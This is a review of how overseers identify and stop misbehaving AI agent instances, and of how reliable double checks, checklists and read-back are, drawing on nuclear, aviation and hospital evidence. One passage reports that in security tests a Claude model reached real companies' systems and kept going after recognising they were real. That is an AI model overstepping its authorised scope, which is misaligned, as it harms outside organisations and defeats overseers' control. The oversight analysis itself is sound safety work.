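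Many companies' logs may be no more specific. An entry such as "billing agent deleted 300 files" could refer to any of forty instances providing that service. Instances can also start others. If instance 17 started a helper that is deleting the files, stopping 17 may leave the helper running. Other helpers may be gone before anyone looks for them. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that systems increasingly create, clone and destroy such helpers quickly, which makes it hard to give each one a distinct identity.

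### A label that moves after a restart

A company might run two copies of a billing agent from the same checkpoint, with a dashboard that labels them worker-1 and worker-2 in the order they connected.

| Time | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Starts as worker-1 | Starts as worker-2 |
| 14:02 | Deletes files, and an alarm reports "worker-1" | Works normally |
| 14:05 | Restarts with the server, connects second, becomes worker-2 | Restarts with the server, connects first, becomes worker-1 |
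| 14:09 | Continues deleting files | The overseer reads the alarm and stops "worker-1" |
| 14:20 | A second alarm reports "worker-2" | Stopped |

The overseer follows the alarm exactly and stops the healthy copy. She meant to stop the copy that was deleting files, so this is a slip, although rereading the label would not have helped. For eleven minutes she believes the problem is solved.

After the second alarm, both copies appear to have misbehaved, which suggests that the fault is in their shared checkpoint. She may then roll back the whole deployment because of a fault in one session.

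Now suppose each copy has a permanent identifier, billing:7f3a for copy A and billing:c81e for copy B, which the company never reuses. The format comes from a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which one part identifies the system and the other the instance. They add that appending the exact time the instance was created could be useful. They also tentatively suggest that a session reloaded from a saved state should keep its identifier, because its earlier incidents may help people understand its behaviour.

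The 14:02 alarm now reports that billing:7f3a, running since 09:00:12, has deleted files. The overseer enters the identifier and start time into the stop command. The command fails because no running copy has that start time. She looks up 7f3a in the log and finds that it reloaded its saved session at 14:05:40 and now appears on the dashboard as worker-2. She stops that run and leaves c81e alone. She then checks that the log records 7f3a as stopped and that the deletions have ended.

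The identifier alone would have led her to the right copy, but the start time shows her that something has changed since the alarm. If copy A had restarted with an empty session, whatever caused the deletions might be gone, and she would want to know that before stopping it. Chan and colleagues compare agent instances to running programs, which computer administrators identify by numbers called process IDs. Administrators face a similar problem because operating systems reuse these numbers, so a careful administrator also checks when the program started.

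A permanent identifier doesn't help if the alarm points to the wrong copy, and AI systems that diagnose failures often name the wrong agent.

### Stopping too little or too much

The overseer can also identify the right instance but act at the wrong level. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between model identity (the weights), agent identity (the instructions and tools), workload identity (one running process) and delegated identity (permission to act for someone). Faults can arise at each level, and stopping one session fixes only some of them.

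| Where the fault lies | What needs action | Result of stopping one session |
|---|---|---|
| One session, such as a malicious instruction in a web page it read | That session | The fault ends, unless the session has passed it on |
| Instructions or tools that many instances share | Every instance with that configuration | The replacement starts with the same fault |
| The checkpoint's weights | Every deployment of the checkpoint, and perhaps models trained further from it | Other copies can still fail |
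| A stolen or overly broad credential | The credential | Anyone else who holds it can still use it |

When only one instance in forty misbehaves, the checkpoint may still be at fault. Suppose a flaw in the weights shows up in one session in a hundred. Across forty independent sessions, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 33%, and when there is a failure, about four times in five it affects exactly one session. An overseer would therefore usually first see a rare checkpoint fault as a single bad instance. She could learn more by giving the same task to many fresh instances, provided she knows they come from the same checkpoint.

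An overseer can avoid having to choose an instance by acting on all of them. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack had been running. As a result, the METR investigators could not question the model or run new tests on it. The other 5% or so of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate model, so deactivating the research model would not have stopped any of them that were still running.

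Stopping an agent, even at the right level, doesn't undo what it has already done. Casper and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and assign the reversal to whoever controls the system in which the agent ran. An overseer who can stop instance 17 may have no access to the server where it deleted the files. She would need to tell that server's operator which instance was responsible and when it was running.

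### The company name in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies a misconfiguration as the common cause. The models had internet access, although their prompts said they did not. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

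A wrongly specified target clearly contributed to one of the three incidents. Anthropic's evaluation partner had invented a target company whose name matched the domain name of a real company's website. In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and mistook it for the intended target.

In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop, so the shared name does not fully explain what it did. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

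The name did not play this role in the other two incidents. In one, a different model could not reach its intended target and looked for alternatives. In the other, the model did not know that the affected company existed. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

These errors concerned the systems the models were supposed to test their skills on. Anthropic's account describes no confusion about which model it was evaluating, so the incidents are not examples of testing the wrong checkpoint.

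### Identifiers and registries

Chan and colleagues proposed instance identifiers in 2024 partly to help people shut down malfunctioning agents. In their example, one agent disrupts several websites and discussion forums. Each service reports the same identifier to the company running the agent, which can then find and stop the agent. Existing credentials don't identify individual agents well. An API token usually identifies a user or device, and only within one service. A user account doesn't distinguish between agents belonging to the same person.

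The proposal would also link each instance to any instances it creates, so an investigator could trace a helper instance back to its source. Users could evade this by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand. If identifiers are easy to fake, someone could also attach another user's identifier to their own agent, and an overseer who trusted it would stop the wrong instance. The 2024 paper therefore recommends that investigators not rely on identifiers alone.

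*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the methods and infrastructure that safety controls depend on. The identifier proposed in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) may also fail to distinguish two copies of an agent. It combines the agent's program, security settings, user and a readable name. If one user starts two copies with the same program, settings and name, their identifiers match, and an overseer would need something else, such as a start time, to tell them apart.

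SPIFFE, the most mature standard in the review by Otsuka and colleagues, gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking the program's identity. The payments company Block uses it in production. Otsuka and colleagues say this kind of certificate can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of an agent. However, the properties they list for checking include the user account and the software image, which are often the same for every copy. Each copy would get its own certificate, but all the certificates could carry the same name unless the operator registers a property that differs between copies.

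Several companies have already deployed identity systems for agents. According to Casper and colleagues, Google Cloud gives each agent an identity tied to the environment where it runs, and Alibaba Cloud manages agents' identities and credentials. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, and Cloudflare checks similar signatures for websites. A signature lets a website verify that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but an overseer at OpenAI who wanted to stop one session would also need to know which session sent the request.

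Public registries are at an earlier stage. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification, and a Chinese standards committee is working on identifiers for agent software and individual instances. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper on agent identity but no implementation guidance by the April 2026 review.

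A public registry can show who is responsible for an agent, but an overseer who needs to stop one copy depends on her own company's list of running agents. That list is easier to build than a public registry. Chan and colleagues note that agent identifiers are only useful if other parties recognise them, but a company that controls both its agents and its stop command doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt its format. The company still has to keep the list complete as agents start and stop. Casper and colleagues leave the safe retirement of agents to future work, including how to end the helpers and background tasks an agent has started and how to revoke its credentials.

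## How much does a second check add?

According to the most widely used estimates, a second person who works out the target independently misses perhaps one wrong choice in ten, while one who relies heavily on the first person misses more than half. Companies often call both arrangements a double check. The evidence comes from nuclear event reports, reliability engineers' estimates, experiments with students and nurses, and observation in a children's hospital. None of it concerns people choosing among running copies of an AI model.

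### Four kinds of check

In a self-check, the person about to act pauses and compares the object with the one they intended. In a peer check, a colleague also looks, usually because the person asked. In concurrent verification, someone else must watch and agree before the action goes ahead. In independent verification, a second party establishes the target or its state separately, at a different time or from different evidence.

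Suppose instance 17 is deleting files. One overseer means to stop it but types 71, which is a slip. Another misreads the logs and believes 71 is at fault, which is a misidentification.

| Check | Overseer who typed 71 by mistake | Overseer who wrongly blames 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Catches it if she compares the command with the alarm | Unlikely to help, because the command matches her belief |
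| Peer check | Catches it if the colleague knows she wants 17 | Helps only if the colleague asks for her evidence |
| Concurrent verification | Catches it before the command runs | Helps only if the second person has read the logs |
| Independent verification | Catches it, though perhaps after the command has run | Catches it if the second person works from the logs without seeing her answer |

Plants often verify independently after the action, by sending a second person to look at the valve later. That works when closing the wrong valve does no harm for an hour and anyone can reopen it, but it doesn't help when someone has deleted the wrong database. If an action is irreversible, the second person has to look up the target alone, and the two people have to compare answers before either acts.

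Calvert Cliffs chose a concurrent check after an operator disconnected a running saltwater pump in December 1983. *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train* describes the new rule, which required two operators to go to every disconnect of that type. Before operating the disconnect, one had to demonstrate to the other that it was the correct one. This should catch an operator at the wrong pump, but it would not catch an order that named the wrong pump unless the second operator knew what the job was for. The maintenance worker at Trojan found the mistake because he had come to work on pump A and the tags had closed off pump B.

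### Independent in name only

Persinko and Ramey-Smith found that staff had misunderstood independent verification in four of the wrong-target events they investigated from 1983 and 1984. In some cases two people had checked together, and in others the checker had looked at something that did not show what he needed to know. The investigators don't list the four events, but comments in their appendix suggest they happened at LaSalle, D. C. Cook, McGuire and Turkey Point.

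In November 1983, an electrician at LaSalle was installing numerous jumpers (temporary wires) in Unit 2's panels. One jumper belonged in a Unit 1 panel, but he put it in a Unit 2 panel. An operator verified the work and missed the error, which was discovered a month later when a Unit 1 air-cleaning system failed to start. According to the NRC's summary, the check may not have been independent because the operator had been with the electrician during the installation. The backs of the panels also had no labels, so the operator had little to identify the correct panel by except where the electrician was already working.

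At McGuire, the second person used the same eight-inverter procedure that had confused the first, so he had no separate source for identifying the right inverter.

The D. C. Cook case involved a valve with a numbered seal. The plant's verification procedure emphasised recording the seal number instead of checking the valve's position, so a checker could follow it carefully and still leave the valve in the wrong position. The checkers at Turkey Point made a similar error when they looked at the locks.

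Persinko and Ramey-Smith wanted the NRC to define independent verification more clearly, for example as a check at a different place or time, and to say what training a checker needs and what the checker should observe. The last item matters a good deal because checking at a different time doesn't help if the checker looks at the wrong indicator. The checks at Turkey Point took place over five days, so they easily met a requirement for a difference in time.

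We can't calculate a failure rate for verification from these four events. A check that catches the wrong valve before anything happens usually produces no event report, so nobody knows how many times the same programmes worked.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Dependence is the degree to which a checker is more likely to err when the first party has already erred. The usual method for calculating it comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983), which engineers use to estimate how often people will make errors in a plant.

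Let N be the probability that a checker working alone misses an error. The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for the probability that the checker misses an error the first person has made. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the formulas and show that they are all versions of one equation:

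probability of a miss = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the weight given to complete dependence. One way to read the equation is that the checker repeats the first person's error in a fraction a of cases, and does as well as she would alone in the rest.

The table applies the formulas to an invented example. An AI system names the wrong target 5% of the time, and a person who checks it has an N of 0.1.

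| Dependence | Weight a | Probability of a miss | With N = 0.1 | Wrong targets that pass, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 0.10 | 0.50% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.73% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 1.14% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 2.75% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00% |

Without a check, 50 wrong targets would go through in 1,000 cases. An independent checker would let through 5 of them, and a highly dependent one would let through 27 or 28.

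Under high dependence, a more skilled checker helps little. If training cut N, her error rate when working independently, from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of wrong targets she missed would fall only from 55% to 50.5%. If N stayed at 0.1 but she got her own evidence, and dependence fell from high to low, the share would drop to 14.5%. A company that can fund only one improvement should probably choose making the checker less dependent on the proposal.

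An error rate of 5% is also optimistic for an AI. The better methods in the 2026 benchmarks named the wrong agent in at least 15% of failed runs. If the AI were wrong in 30% of cases and the checker stayed the same, 3% of all cases would go through wrong with no dependence and 16.5% with high dependence.

(The formulas leave out the checker's false objections. Of 1,000 proposals in the invented case, 950 are right. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of those, she would hold up 19 good actions while catching at most 45 bad ones. A delay of that kind is cheap when an agent has stopped to ask permission and expensive when it is deleting files.)

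### Where the handbook's values come from

Bell and Swain (1983) work through an example in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. A reactor is slowly losing cooling water, and two senior operators remain in the control room. One works the switches while the other is on the telephone, directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain assume high dependence between the two, because the man on the telephone will mostly rely on the man at the switches to do his part correctly. They expect the man on the telephone to catch about half of the other's errors.

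The handbook gives a 0.003 chance of selecting the wrong control when similar controls stand together and only their labels distinguish them. For controls arranged in clear functional groups, the chance is 0.001. Bell and Swain double these values for the stress of an emergency, which raises the chance of selecting the wrong switch among similar ones to 0.006. With high dependence between the operators, the second misses the error with probability (1 + 0.006)/2, or 0.503, so about 3 errors per 1,000 selections remain. If the two operators were fully independent, about 36 per million would remain.

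N in that example is the second operator's chance of picking the wrong switch. The chance of missing someone else's error is usually higher. The 1983 handbook estimates it at 0.1 for routine checks with written material, 0.2 for routine checks without it, and 0.5 when one member of a two-person team checks the other as they work. The invented case uses the handbook's figure for a fairly well-organised routine check.

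Bell and Swain also give rounded miss probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence, but only where N is 0.01 or less. If N were 0.1, the rounded value for low dependence would make a dependent checker seem half as likely to miss an error as an independent one.

None of these numbers comes from measuring people who check AI systems, and few come from measuring people in nuclear plants. Bell and Swain write that most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks in other settings, and that its uncertainty ranges are based on judgement. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. That is a sensible limit for the table above too. Readers can use it to see that separating the checker helps more than training her, but not to predict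 that 2.75% of a company's stop commands will hit the wrong instance.

The weights have even less support. According to Yang and Park, the values of 5%, 14.3% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments in which students start up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they counted how often students who failed at the first action also failed at the second. The weights ranged from 20% to 100%, well above the handbook's value for low dependence.

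I don't think anyone should replace the old weights with these yet. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and one of the estimates of 100% comes from a single student who got both steps wrong. The table contains no example of zero dependence, because every pair in it had at least one joint failure. The study also looked at successive actions by the same person, whereas a checker is a different person. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the screen, an early result that fits the advice to separate the evidence.

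The NRC published a newer model in 2021. With it, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, instead of choosing a level based on what the two actions have in common. For a wrong target, the analyst would ask what the checker now sees. For example, after an AI has named instance 71, the checker may have a dashboard open at instance 71's log, with instance 17's log two clicks away.

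### Two students at one screen

Adding a second student made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight-task experiment. In each of the 48 pairs, the student acting as pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. To prevent a wrong response, the co-pilot had to notice that the aid was wrong and stop the pilot from pressing the button.

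Across the whole experiment, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If a co-pilot had caught errors independently and as well as a student working alone, a pair would have followed about 29%, or 1.8 of the six. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a drop that large. Under the handbook's formula for high dependence, the pairs would have followed about 2.5, and the experiment could have missed a difference that small. The result is therefore strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't prove that the co-pilots were useless.

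A 1998 conference abstract on this experiment and the 2000 journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick differ on which errors the training reduced. In the journal article, only commission errors fell. The article is the better source to follow because it matches the results in Skitka's full report to NASA.

Skitka mentions a parallel study at NASA Ames in which pairs of pilots also continued to make these errors. That study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

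Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result from the experiment. People often work harder when others are present. In a 1920 study by Floyd Allport, 93% of participants came up with more word associations in the presence of others than alone. But people also make less effort when others share the job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a computer screen as the same people made alone.

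A second person can still help despite loafing. Suppose someone alone misses 10% of signals, and sharing the job raises that to 20%. If the two people's misses are otherwise independent, both will miss the same signal only 4% of the time, which is still better than 10%. When sharing doubles the miss rate, a pair does worse than one person only if that person alone would miss more than a quarter of the signals. The students with the flight task missed well over a quarter of the wrong instructions. A second person may help least on checks that people already do badly.

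### Nurses and medication

Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, particularly for children's medicines and for drugs that are dangerous in the wrong dose. Studies usually count wrong-target errors (giving the wrong drug, or the right drug to the wrong patient) together with wrong doses, which are not wrong-target errors.

The most detailed observational study is by Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses did one for over 90% of those. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the answer to a dose calculation.

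Among doses that required a double check, errors were not significantly less common when nurses did one. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. The error result applies to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to assess. The comparison group, 231 doses for which nurses skipped the required check or left it incomplete, was also small and possibly unusual.

For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check. They did so for about a quarter of these, and errors were less likely when they did. Checks may work better when nurses want them, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful to begin with. An observational study can't easily separate these two explanations.

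*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) found a larger benefit. In the trial, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient. The experimenters planted a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

| Planted error | Noticed with a single check | Noticed with a double check |
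|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

The experiment was small, and the real benefit could be much smaller than these percentages suggest. Still, the difference between the two errors makes sense. A second nurse can catch a wrong vial by reading the name on it, but catching a wrong dose means recalculating it from the patient's weight. Two thirds of the wrong doses still got through the double check.

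*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. That isn't evidence that double checks fail. If most double checks are like the ones in the children's hospital, researchers have mainly been studying dependent checks, and the review doesn't provide enough evidence to judge independent ones.

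### A second AI as the checker

An AI system can read a whole log much faster than a person can, and a company can run it on every command, so it could check many actions that nobody would assign to a second person. For catching a mistyped identifier, an ordinary program that compares the command with the approved plan is simpler and more dependable. An AI checker is more useful for judging whether the instance named in the plan is the one at fault, because that requires interpreting the evidence.

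How much a second check adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI that proposed the target. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

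Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, and questions with fixed answers are very different from an incident log, so the 60% isn't an estimate for choosing among forty agents.

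An example can still show how much such agreement could matter. Suppose the first AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a second AI names its own suspect without seeing the first answer, and the company acts only if the two agree. If the second is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first, and its errors spread evenly over the 39 innocent instances, the two will agree on the same wrong instance in about one in 3,900 cases. Now suppose that whenever the first AI is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, and 60% of those errors land on the same instance. The two will then agree on a wrong target in about one in 67 cases. That is better than the first AI's one in 20, but a much smaller improvement than the person approving the command might expect after hearing that two systems agreed.

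A second instance of the same checkpoint is the weakest check, since identical weights given identical logs will often produce the same error. A model from another developer should help somewhat, and giving the second model different evidence may help more. For example, the first AI might read the agent dashboard while the second reads the file server's own access records. If a restart has swapped the labels on two copies, two models that both read the dashboard can blame the wrong copy, however different their training, and so can the person who checks them.

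The wording of the request also affects how independent the check is. An AI asked "Is instance 71 the right one to stop?" has already been given the first answer, like a nurse who has just heard a colleague read out the dose. Asking "Which instance deleted these files?" avoids giving the AI that answer.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second person to check remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, faces on camera with a database. The wrong-target error here is stopping or arresting someone the system has mistaken for someone else.

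Under the article, an organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

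The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, is 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" rules out two officers confirming a match together, but it may not make their checks very independent. The Act's introductory text allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that having the system automatically log the two verifications could be enough. The article does not require the second person to use different evidence, or to decide before seeing the first person's conclusion. Two officers could look at the same pair of photographs and the same match score, ten minutes apart, and both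 confirm the wrong man.

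## Do checklists, challenge-response and read-back catch a wrong target?

Checklists, challenge-response and read-back catch a wrong target when they make someone check the object itself before anyone acts on it. In daily use, people often give the expected answer without checking. The evidence comes from observers on ordinary airline flights, laboratory trials in Japan and reports of surgery on the wrong part of the body. None of it involves people working with an AI system.

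### Before the hand moves

An airline pilot who wants to shut down an engine in flight normally needs the other pilot's agreement. Airlines differ over who does what, but the sequence usually goes like this:

1. One pilot touches the control without moving it and names the engine, for example "number two fuel lever".
2. The other pilot looks at the hand and at the engine instruments, and says "confirmed" if the control belongs to the engine that the instruments show to be failing.
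3. The first pilot moves the control.

The pilots repeat the sequence for each control where a mistake would be serious, such as the throttle, the fuel lever and the fire handle. Comparing the hand with the spoken words catches a slip, such as saying "two" while touching the control for engine one. Comparing the hand with the instruments can also catch a misidentified engine. If the first pilot has misidentified the failed engine, a second pilot who checks only that the hand matches the words will confirm the shutdown of a healthy one.

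This is a form of challenge-response, in which one party asks for a specific item and the other answers with what they read from the object. Airlines use this method for most routine checklists. Degani and Wiener (1993), in *Cockpit Checklists*, point out that it has two safeguards. The pilots set the controls from memory before going through the list, so the list serves as a second check. And one pilot reads out the item while the other answers, so each can catch the other's errors.

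Power plants use three-way communication for spoken orders. The control room says "close valve 2-14", the operator repeats it, and the control room says "correct" or repeats the order. This catches a misheard number but can't catch a wrong order, because the operator will repeat the wrong number accurately. At Three Mile Island in 1983, the control room ordered the wrong filter train into service, and a perfect read-back would not have prevented the error.

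Once at the valve, the operator is supposed to use a self-check that many plants call STAR (stop, think, act, review). He stops, compares the tag with his instructions, operates the valve and then checks that it did what he expected.

Just before the first cut, a surgical team takes a time-out, in which the whole team stops and agrees aloud on the patient, the operation and the site. The time-out is the last step of the Universal Protocol, after a check of the patient's documents and a pen mark on the site. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, made the protocol compulsory in July 2004.

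On Japanese railways, drivers and station staff point at a signal or switch and say its name or state aloud. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches a version for other workplaces that includes a pause. The worker points at the object and names it, raises the hand to the ear while considering whether it is right, then swings the arm down and says "yoshi" ("good").

| Routine | What it compares | Wrong target that gets through |
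|---|---|---|
| Cockpit confirmation | The touched control with the engine instruments | Both pilots misread the instruments, or the second pilot doesn't look |
| Three-way communication | The order given with the order heard | The order names the wrong object |
| STAR | The tag with the instructions | The instructions are wrong, or the tag is |
| Surgical time-out | The patient and the marked site with the documents | The documents and the mark share an error |
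| Pointing and calling | The object with the worker's intention | The worker intends the wrong object |

### Why "checked" is a weak answer

A pilot can say "checked" or "set" about any control in any position, so a listener cannot tell whether he looked at the right control, or looked at all. If a worker has to read out the number on a valve tag, a colleague holding the work order can detect that he is at the wrong valve because the numbers will differ.

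*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) opens with a pilot whose air panel has six switches and two rotary selectors. When his colleague calls "Pressurization?", he looks at one selector and answers "Set". A real crew made a similar omission on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The pilots missed a pressurisation switch in the manual position while preparing the aircraft and again during two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

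Degani and Wiener quote a report from a pilot who wanted the answer to a checklist item to be the value on the instrument, such as "Altimeters—30.10". He noted that this takes no longer to say than "checked and set". They made his proposal the first of their guidelines for checklist design, and they also recommend touching or pointing at the control while answering.

But a specific answer is not always enough. In August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after leaving the ground at Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. During the checklist, the second officer had called "flaps" and the first officer had answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The reply was in the proper form, with two readings and a light, but investigators found that it came less than a second after the call, which left little time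 to look at anything.

The first officer could answer that quickly because he already knew what the reading ought to be. An answer is good evidence of looking only if the person couldn't have given it from habit. Asking for a flap setting that rarely changes is a poor test, and so is asking an engineer for the identifier of a server they restart every week.

Some people look and still see what they expect. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had looked at a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered the checklist as if it were. This is hard to prevent by telling people to look more carefully, because they believe they have looked.

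### What observers saw on ordinary flights

Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews of one American airline, on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They did not tell the crews what they were looking for and took no notes in flight. They kept no counts, so their study shows how checklists fail but not how often.

Pilots often answered as soon as they heard the call, especially when busy on the approach to land. Some pilots reading out the items never looked up from the card to check the answer. Others called several items in a row and then got the answers back in a row. At night, some crews took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. A few pilots touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the list from memory.

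For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from written procedure he could see, however small. He found 899, or about 15 per flight.

| Kind of deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 22 (6%) |
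| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

In 43 of the checklist deviations, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or gave the answer the checklist called for when the control was in the wrong position. One captain said "On" for an air supply that was off.

The 18% needs careful interpretation. A deviation is not necessarily an error, and most of these had no consequences that Berman could see. Pilots may also have noticed some and let them pass. An earlier study that Dismukes and Berman cite, which probably ignored more of the trivial cases, found that crews caught 36% of errors. Crews also did most things correctly. One airline's ten checklists had 197 calls and answers, so Dismukes and Berman put the rate of deviation at well under 1% per opportunity. Berman was also the only observer on each flight, so nobody could check his judgement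 against another observer's.

None of the figures is a rate of wrong-target errors, but they show that pilots corrected some kinds of deviation far more often than others. Pilots corrected 14 of 18 mistakes on the panel that controls the autopilot and 32 of 62 failures to set up the aircraft's systems properly, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong setting stays on the panel, where either pilot can notice it later, whereas an omitted verification leaves no sign. A company that relies on its staff to report omitted verifications will therefore hear about very few of them.

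Rank also mattered. Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made when the first officer was flying, while first officers corrected 12.1% of those made when the captain was flying. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. Either way, a confirmation step depends on a junior person being willing to withhold confirmation.

### Does read-back reduce errors?

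At least one experiment has tested ways of confirming spoken orders. Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (*Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, 2019) compared talk-back, in which the listener repeats the message, with confirmation-talk at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Each method halved communication errors. The result supports using them, but the published summary omits the number of participants and the original error rate, so it doesn't show how much a control room would gain. The experiment also counted communication errors, not how often people operated the wrong object.

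### Wrong-site surgery and the Universal Protocol

Operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body are rare, so it is hard to measure whether the time-out prevents them. Kwaan and colleagues (2006), in *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery*, searched the claims and reports of a malpractice insurer covering about 2.8 million operations. Leaving out operations on the spine, they found 25 on the wrong site, or roughly one in 113,000. At that rate, a hospital doing 20,000 operations a year would expect one every five or six years, so three years without a case would not show that a new protocol worked.

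The same study examined 13 cases with available records and concluded that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight. In others, the error was in the records long before the patient reached the operating theatre.

Stahel and colleagues (2010), in *Wrong-Site and Wrong-Patient Procedures in the Universal Protocol Era*, examined reports that Colorado doctors made to their insurer between January 2002 and June 2008, which included 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures. In 72% of the wrong-site cases, nobody had performed a time-out. That could mean that time-outs prevent most such errors, but we can't tell without knowing how often surgeons also skipped the time-out in uneventful operations. If they skipped it in most of those, the 72% would be unremarkable.

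Among the wrong-patient procedures, 56% involved an error in diagnosis. For example, a laboratory might mix up two patients' samples, so that the healthy patient is sent for surgery. As with the miscopied valve number, the mistake comes before the check. The team can stop, read the wristband, agree on every item and still operate on someone who doesn't need it.

The study covers years before and after July 2004, but doctors may have become more willing to report these errors after the protocol drew attention to them. Its counts therefore can't show whether the true rate fell. The Joint Commission's own figures can't show this either, because hospitals report most serious events voluntarily, and the Commission warns against using its totals to work out rates or trends. For 2023 it recorded 1,411 serious events of all kinds, about 8% of them wrong surgeries, so wrong-site surgery was still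 happening almost twenty years after the protocol became compulsory.

### The trial behind the "85 percent"

Safety courses often claim that pointing and calling cuts errors by about 85%. The number comes from an experiment by Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*. Participants saw coloured circles on a screen in random order and pressed the button of the matching colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The labour ministry's guide gives the results and credits them to the Railway Technical Research Institute in 1994.

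| Before pressing the button | Wrong presses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38% | |
| Say the colour | 1.00% | 58% |
| Point | 0.75% | 68% |
| Point and say the colour | 0.38% | 84% |

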